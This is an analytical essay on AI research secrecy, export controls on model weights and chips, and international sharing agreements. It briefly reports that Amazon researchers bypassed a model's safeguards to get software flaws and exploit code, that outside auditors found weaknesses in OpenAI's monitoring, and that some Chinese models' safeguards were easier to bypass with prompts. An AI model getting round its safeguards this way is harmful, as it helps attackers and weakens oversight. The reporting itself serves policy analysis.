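On 22 October, it emerged that some of the three dismissed researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI had not approved the app but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt was one of the people METR had sent to investigate, so the messages could have been ordinary work, a breach of the rules, or both.

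Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what the messages contained. A company has a legitimate interest in where its secrets go, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But employees who see colleagues escorted out after working with an auditor will probably be more careful about what they tell the next auditor, whatever the true reason was. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor, and how, would protect both sides. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

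eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers an earlier complaint, in which a departing employee claimed that OpenAI had suppressed research. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research.

### Limits on people

Much of what researchers know is not written down, so governments also restrict who may study, travel and work together. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that support China's military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fundamental research is exempt, so a Chinese student can join a university project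 whose results will be published but may need a licence to work on a similar project at a company.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they might reveal confidential information.

Sanctions can affect science even where the law exempts it. When the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE reversed the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Visas are a more ordinary obstacle. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers had trouble entering the United States.

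According to Stanford's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. Politics may explain only part of the slowdown, because the pandemic had stopped most travel by then.

Two studies with comparison groups give better evidence, though neither is specifically about AI. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to those who had collaborated with researchers elsewhere. After the US government began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, the output of the first group fell relative to the second. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China and found that those with earlier American co-authors later published weaker work. The pressure therefore slowed Chinese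 science somewhat, and American science as well.

It may also have pushed scientists to leave the country. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and some who considered leaving may stay. But those who do leave take with them the kind of knowledge that the restrictions are supposed to keep in the country.

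### Slower rivals or slower corrections

Secrecy slows rivals, usually by months. The two students matched GPT-2 in six months, and DeepSeek matched o1 in about four. Other closed developers took about a year to match GPT-4, and the first comparable open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, came out 16 months after it. Secrecy explains only part of these longer delays, because GPT-4 was also very expensive to train.

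Errors that go undiscovered because research is withheld are harder to count, but R1 is a good example of a mistake found through openness. DeepSeek had reported that the model's answers grew longer during training and presented this as the model learning to think for longer. Two months after the paper came out, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the training formula was partly responsible, because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length. With a score of −0.58, the penalty is 0.0058 per word for a 100-word answer but only 0.00058 per word for a 1,000-word answer. The model was therefore learning to make its wrong answers longer. Anyone with the formula could check this, and other developers could stop copying the mistake.

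Nobody outside OpenAI could have found a similar mistake in o1. Landay argues more broadly in Stanford HAI's article that without the training data, researchers can only watch a finished model and guess why it behaves as it does. Similarly, if a developer won't say whether the test questions were in the training data, a high benchmark score may reflect either ability or memorization.

However, a company can let some outsiders look for mistakes without publishing its methods for rivals to see. METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because they had access to it, and OpenAI could fix those weaknesses before attackers read about them. But a company that doesn't publish loses the chance that someone it would never have thought of inviting, like the two students who copied GPT-2, will notice something.

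The argument for secrecy is strongest for frontier training methods, where a few months' lead may give a company time for safety work, provided it uses the time that way. The argument is much weaker for safety failures the company has already fixed. Publishing those failures does little to help rivals get ahead, and keeping them secret leaves other people exposed until they learn of them.

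## Government restrictions on model weights: what was tried and what followed

A company can keep its weights secret by not publishing them, but a government that wants to stop others from publishing, selling or using a model needs a legal instrument. Governments have usually chosen export controls. American officials had long used these controls on encryption, which, like model weights, can be copied for free. In the 1990s they tried to keep strong encryption inside the country, but they dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

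### Encryption, speech and centrifuges

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department. Permission for weak encryption was easier to get, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, which made the American version 2^88 times harder to break by trial and error. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the foreign version in eight days.

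US export rules on encryption software did not apply to printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book that anyone could legally post to Europe. Two years later volunteers there scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued (*Bernstein v. United States*). A district judge ruled that source code, the text programmers write to make software, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, faced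 no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The case did not settle whether code is speech, though people often cite it as if it did. The appeals court withdrew the judgment a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Since then, anyone has been allowed to post encryption source code online as long as they notify the government. In 2000 another appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, but that the government may also consider what the code does.

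Weights are a harder case than source code. The 1999 judges reasoned that programmers read source code to learn ideas from each other, and they left open whether code that only machines read has the same protection. Nobody reads billions of weights for their ideas, though researchers analyse them to learn how a model works. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but advises governments to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That seems right, since deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal are good practice whatever the courts decide.

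Officials who favour controls tend to prefer nuclear comparisons. On 30 June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Weights spread like encryption code, because copying them is free and the copies don't pass through customs. But they are also a little like centrifuges, because using them can require a lot of hardware. The encryption program PGP ran on any home computer, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes, so holding the model in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

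*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a senior engineer at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, making a similar point. The engineer said most people lack the computing power to run such a model at a scale that would threaten China's security. That may be true of threats to a whole country, but a gang that attacks hospitals needs much less computing power, and it can rent 18 chips. Hardware is therefore a real obstacle only to large-scale use, but that is still a reason to think controls on chips have better prospects than controls on weight files.

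### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American export rule to cover model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, to any other country. It exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, because the government had judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

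*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. Oddly, an American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download. But requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download protects nothing. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of models the rule covered.

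The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier for buying chips. The episode is poor evidence about controls on weights, because those objections were mainly to the chip controls and companies never had to comply with the weight controls.

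By August 2026, when Cheung and Wang concluded that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights, the Commerce Department had already used export controls to shut down two closed models. Their conclusion is therefore too broad, but it is a fair description of the legal position on published weights.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users, including Americans.

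The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce that demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could still do with a Chinese company's model. But this account comes from the company under investigation, and the government has not published its evidence.

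The government ended the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan lists the conditions set out in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

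Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The order therefore produced a safeguard and closer cooperation, but nearly all customers lost access to the models for 18 days. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous the Amazon technique was. Anthropic says it was hardly dangerous at all. If so, the government could have asked for the same changes while the models stayed online.

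The legal basis was also doubtful. Anthropic's weights never left its servers, and foreign customers received only answers. The letter lifting the order, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), refers to exports and "deemed" exports, the legal term for showing technology to foreigners inside the United States. But asking a model to fix a spreadsheet hardly shows the user the technology inside it. Congress has been considering a bill to clarify that export law covers some foreign use of American chips over the internet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. If the law needs clarifying for chips, it is probably unclear for models too. Anthropic obeyed the order and it ended quickly, so its legal basis remained unsettled.

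Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but that this order did not meet that standard. It also warned that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general rule, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need checks on users' nationality. Such checks would make a future export order less disruptive for Americans, which might make the government more willing to issue one. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an export order. Such a request is harder to challenge than an order because there is no legal document to take to court. Sobhan reports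 that some European lawmakers called the American government's power to issue such orders a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

### Kimi K3 and the proposals for a ban

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for coding web pages, the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Officials in Washington had known for eleven days that the release was coming, but they had no obvious power to stop it.

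US officials discussed banning open models by country of origin, or requiring products to be labeled with the origin of their model. Lawfare, a website on law and security, reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that sanctions were "on the table". According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for distillation. The July industry letter was a response to these ideas.

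Export controls are poorly suited to restricting American access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 because they govern what leaves the United States. Although they could stop American companies from selling to Moonshot, they could not stop people in the United States from downloading its model. Sanctions could forbid dealings with Moonshot, but the main American sanctions law does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials". In 2020, judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

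Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because the app gave a Chinese company access to data on millions of Americans. The same argument supports restricting DeepSeek's hosted service, but it is much weaker for a downloaded model, which can run on a computer in the United States without sending any data to China.

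Liability for hosts would be the easiest of these measures to enforce, because the large hosting companies are American and have money to lose. But it would mostly affect law-abiding users, who get their models from these companies, since attackers could download the same files from a site abroad.

The most prominent argument against open weights came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, which would gain from having fewer free competitors. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Ball called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. The article replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and that defenders benefit from a mix of open and closed models. Bostrom raised the same worry as Ball in 2017 without resolving it, and nothing that happened in July settles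 it.

Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This middle position is more defensible than either extreme, but it is hard to enforce because an American regulator can fine an American developer far more easily than a Chinese one such as Moonshot.

An October order on DeepSeek dealt only with federal procurement, but the government had not banned Chinese open models by then. Procurement rules govern what agencies buy and what their suppliers provide, and don't restrict what other companies and universities download.

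### China's draft catalogue

China's government was also considering restrictions at the time. In early July, its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and CNAS reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. About ten days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source.

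Chinese legal scholars had already proposed a compromise. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. It would add 40 entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Fourteen of the 40 would be prohibited from export, and the rest would require a licence.

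The prohibited AI entries include the core technology of large models trained on China's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They also include technology for using AI to write and vary malicious code. The restricted entries include AI-assisted searches for software flaws, voiceprint recognition and the design of some advanced chips. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises that the entries on general models target those near the top of the rankings. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated.

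How a company sends its model abroad matters as much as which model it is. The state news agency's account of the ministry's explanation, Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), distinguishes these cases:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
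| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

This is almost the reverse of the American order of June. That order cut off foreigners who used a model on American servers, while the Chinese approach would leave hosted use alone and require a license to transfer the model itself. The Chinese approach is better suited to keeping control, because hosted access can be withdrawn and a transferred model can't be taken back. It also leaves Chinese companies free to earn money abroad.

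### Whether Beijing is keeping its models open

The ministry presents the draft as protecting openness. Its spokesperson said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that open-source releases would get a licence almost as soon as companies apply. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), DeepSeek and Alibaba could also continue to expand abroad. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), notes that an export control is usually not an export ban. The draft is also less strict than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for frontier open-source models.

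Catherine Thorbecke gives a less reassuring reading of the draft in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). In her view, Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. CNAS later described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. On this reading, the need for a licence matters more than the fact that approval is automatic. A company that used to upload model weights whenever it liked would have to tell the government first, and the ministry could approve every application this year, then start refusing them next year without a new law.

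Both readings fit the text, and they mostly concern different periods. The ministry's account is probably accurate for the next few releases. Thorbecke's is better for the longer term, partly because two of the entries can be read narrowly or broadly. Any strong general model can help people find software flaws, and most can write malicious code if someone removes their safeguards. Little will change if officials apply these entries only to specialised hacking systems, but if they also apply them to general models, the best open models could need a licence or fall under the prohibition, which automatic approval does not lift.

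The rules also give companies a commercial reason to keep their models closed, because they exclude hosted services. A developer has to apply for a licence to publish its weights but not to sell access through an API. The extra work is small, but it could matter to a company like Alibaba, which already keeps some of its best models closed and whose managers reportedly care more about API revenue than its engineers do.

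The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but its registration requirement has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry until the final catalogue takes effect. Xu notes that the requirement covers exports already under way, so the ministry has been learning who sends what to whom while the formal controls are still a draft. In early December, DeepSeek's short-lived policy summary described stricter approval for its strongest open releases. This is consistent with companies preparing for a stricter system, but DeepSeek could equally have been reacting to its own test results.

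Thorbecke warns that a closure would be devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad. That seems too strong for the first months, because they would keep the models they had already downloaded. The damage would come later, as their copies fell further behind newer models.

### Controls on chips and remote computing

Chinese companies have used advanced American chips without importing them by renting computers in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a path of least resistance around export controls. On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted this practice with a new rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

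The Business Times reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. The slower schedule would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, assuming each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. That would be a large effect for one rule, since the general lag is about four months.

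The effect may be smaller than this. Moonshot will probably keep some of its access, and a company that dislikes a rule has reason to describe its effects as severe. Other Chinese companies release models between Moonshot's releases, though the rule could slow them too. By 5 December the rule had been in force for only 16 days, and most of the training for a model released this winter will have taken place before November.

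The existing gap in computing power is a better guide to how much chips matter. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind because of it. Cheung and Wang also cite spending of at least $350 billion on AI by the four largest American technology companies in 2025, against less than $40 billion by their Chinese counterparts. Yet on the published tests, the best open models are only three to eight months behind. Liang may be counting models that American labs have not released, or distillation and published research may make up for much of the missing hardware. In either case, the gap between public models is much smaller than the twentyfold gap in computing power.

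American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects these sales to help China build better frontier models. A Chinese lab that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may be able to buy some to use in China.

### Whether restriction drives users elsewhere

Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Its reasoning is that most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open ones they can get. Lawfare argues more broadly that denying rivals access to AI does not keep the United States ahead. In contrast, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,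 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The export controls on encryption support the argument about displacement. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many of them as strong as the products American companies were forbidden to export. The survey could not show how many of these would have existed without the controls. The controls also harmed security at home. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption once required for exports, which programmers had never removed.

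People debate this more confidently than the evidence from AI warrants. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, when no American rule restricted open weights but American companies had chosen to keep their best models closed. This shows that users turn to foreign models when good domestic ones are scarce, and they would presumably do the same if a law caused the scarcity. The June order might have tested this directly, but it lasted 18 days, and the European complaints about it are statements by politicians rather than counts of customers who left.

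The two claims are compatible because open models are easier to replace than chips. Someone who loses access to one open model can download another of about the same quality that afternoon. A company that loses access to Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers, and Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. So if one country restricts weights, the main effect will be that users switch to other models, while restricting chips can slow the companies that train the models, at least until Chinese factories catch up.

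However, chip controls add to a shortage that already gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. Cheung and Wang add that developers around the world then improve the models for free, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models. Distrust abroad is another reason to publish. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". The November rule may therefore slow Chinese companies down while giving them more reason to publish the models they train.

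## What international agreements and institutions say about sharing

The United States and China have each written controls on exporting AI, yet both have also endorsed texts that call for sharing it more widely. Endorsing such a text does not mean a state will follow it. China's president called for more open-source AI in July 2026, and three months later the country's commerce ministry proposed export licences for some of it. Comparing the texts still shows which kinds of sharing governments can agree on and how each government leaves itself room not to share.

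### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these texts that a regulator can enforce with fines. Its rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

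Developers of these models have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The training data can stay private, so many models that are only open-weight count as open source under the Act. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the licensing condition. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence fails that condition if it forbids commercial use or excludes companies with very large numbers of users.

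The exemption from those duties does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Regulators presume this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

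Some strong open models may fall below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so a model of that design would reach 10^25 calculations after about 34 trillion tokens (10^25 / (6 × 49 billion)). With the 20 trillion tokens that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it would reach only 59 per cent of the threshold. Later training adds to the total, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but officials may not decide to do so before the weights are released.

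The duty to prevent theft makes little sense for model weights that anyone can download. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers need to secure the weights only until they publish them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. The Biden administration used similar reasoning when it exempted weaker closed models from its 2025 export rule.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. Withdrawing an open model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, so for open models the Act is most useful before release.

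### The UN's compact, panel and dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the UN's member states committed to developing and spreading open AI models, open data and open standards. They also promised to improve developing countries' access to models, training data and computing power. The main security condition is that open models and other "digital public goods" should follow the law and "do no harm". Nobody has the job of deciding whether a particular model meets this condition, and the compact is not a treaty. Governments are therefore free to use the phrase "do no harm" against almost any strong general model, or to ignore it.

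In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies that the compact had called for, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. Both deal only with civilian AI. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government or company. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

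The panel finished its first report, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in time for the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the report's finding that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and that governance is mostly voluntary and done by companies.

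CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. The meeting's main product was a summary by the two chairs, which is weaker than a text that governments negotiate. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw views converging. One includes access to technology and the sharing of knowledge but does not mention model weights. Another stresses that countries need capacity as well as access.

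Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that open-source AI lets poorer countries adapt the technology to local needs, but that these countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models and audit their security, Xinhua reported. Both points seem right, and the second limits the benefit of the first. A health ministry that cannot test a model has to trust whoever built it, even if the weights are stored on the ministry's own server.

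Chatham House says the UN process cannot constrain the United States or China. It expects more from technical work among other countries, and favors Costa Rica's suggestion that countries aim for minimum compatibility by 2027, with common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators can compare across countries. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

### The New Delhi declaration

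In February 2026, India hosted the fourth of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration came with several initiatives to widen access to AI. The most relevant is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to help countries get basic AI resources and build systems that suit them. Another is a platform for copying AI projects that have worked elsewhere, and a third collects tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI trustworthy.

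All of this is voluntary, and the signatories took note of the charter without adopting its contents. It also leaves national laws untouched. That security exception is about as wide as possible, because export controls are national laws. The order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 four months later did not breach anything the United States had endorsed in New Delhi.

### China's action plan and its new organisation

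China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Gizmodo's *The U.S. may change strategy in its battle with China* summarises it as a call for international collaboration through open-source communities and joint research. In the plan, the Chinese government proposes cross-border open-source platforms, shared technical documents, and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources, but does not define "non-sensitive". The October 2026 draft of the export catalogue, which China wrote alone, is the closest thing to a definition so far.

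In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping likewise encouraged "open-source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, but also said that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. He asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, apparently referring to American chip controls. He did not address how anyone could keep control of a model whose weights are public.

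According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, but the consensus for open weights may be less durable than they believe. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the reported talk of restrictions came from worry about unsafe AI or about losing know-how to foreigners. The draft catalogue has entries that fit each explanation.

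At the same conference, Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. No major Western democracy joined. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists open-source collaboration among WAICO's purposes and describes the organization as an apparent answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

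Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) lists China's specific pledges. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, and set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union. These pledges are modest. The training places, for example, come to fewer than ten a year per country when spread over more than a hundred countries. None of the pledges concerns model weights, which belong to companies that were already publishing them for their own reasons.

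### The texts side by side

| Text | What is to be shared | With whom | Security exception | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Documentation, test results, incident reports, data summaries | Regulators, customers, the public | Military and national security uses fall outside the Act; open-source exemption ends at systemic risk | Fines and withdrawal orders |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Information on AI's effects on rights and democracy | Other members | Each state may leave out national security | Binding on states that ratify, but no fines |
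| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Open models, open data, standards, computing power | All countries, especially developing ones | Shared goods must "do no harm" | None |
| China's action plan (2025) | Open-source tools, technical documents, data | All countries, especially developing ones | Only "non-sensitive" technology | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Basic AI resources, successful projects, safety tools | Participating countries | National laws apply | None |
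| WAICO (2026) | Training, open-source collaboration | Members and developing countries | AI must be "safe" | None announced |
| US–China statements (September 2026) | Views on risks, notice of incidents | Each other | None stated | None |

No text in the table requires a company or state to give another country weights, code or a dataset. The EU comes closest to compulsory sharing, but it mostly requires information about models, much of which goes to regulators who must keep it confidential. The WHO's pandemic agreement specifies a percentage of vaccines for manufacturers to share, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

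The vaguest texts also attract the most signatures. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. In February 2026 it voted against the UN's panel but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of agreement about sharing, because the drafters may just have removed whatever anyone objected to.

### Whether free models create dependence

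At the Geneva meetings in July, Chinese officials presented open models as a tool for developing countries and contrasted them with expensive, restricted American ones. "Open source is good for all countries", said Yu Xiaohui, who runs a Chinese government think tank, in Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026).

Critics reply that a country that builds on free Chinese models exchanges dependence on one superpower for dependence on another. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the models' popularity strengthens China's bid to lead in writing international rules. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* suggests that Chinese norms might spread more through the models and infrastructure than through any document WAICO produces. It adds that, in some studies, the safeguards of leading Chinese models were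 easier to bypass with prompts than those of comparable Western models.

In Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, China's embassy in Washington answered that Beijing "opposes drawing ideological lines or imposing technological barriers". This does not address the objection, which is about what happens to users later. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who directs Tanzania's ICT Commission, answers it better by developing a national system on which local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American models.

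Mwasaga's plan works because open weights make Tanzania only weakly dependent on China. Tanzania can keep and retrain any model it has downloaded, whatever Beijing decides. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons.

But a country that has the file can still depend on others for newer versions, chips, data centres and people who know the system. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, and Chinese state loans paid for it. If the cloud service, the training courses and the model all come from one country, replacing the model alone may do little to reduce dependence. The critics' concerns are mostly justified for these packages, and much less so for the weights. A government can check how dependent it is by estimating how long it would take to run the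 same service on another country's model, and by trying the switch once before it has to.

### Exchanges that already work

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments state common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do something together. Nearly everything in the table is coordination. The working exchanges are fewer, and they are used almost entirely to share findings.

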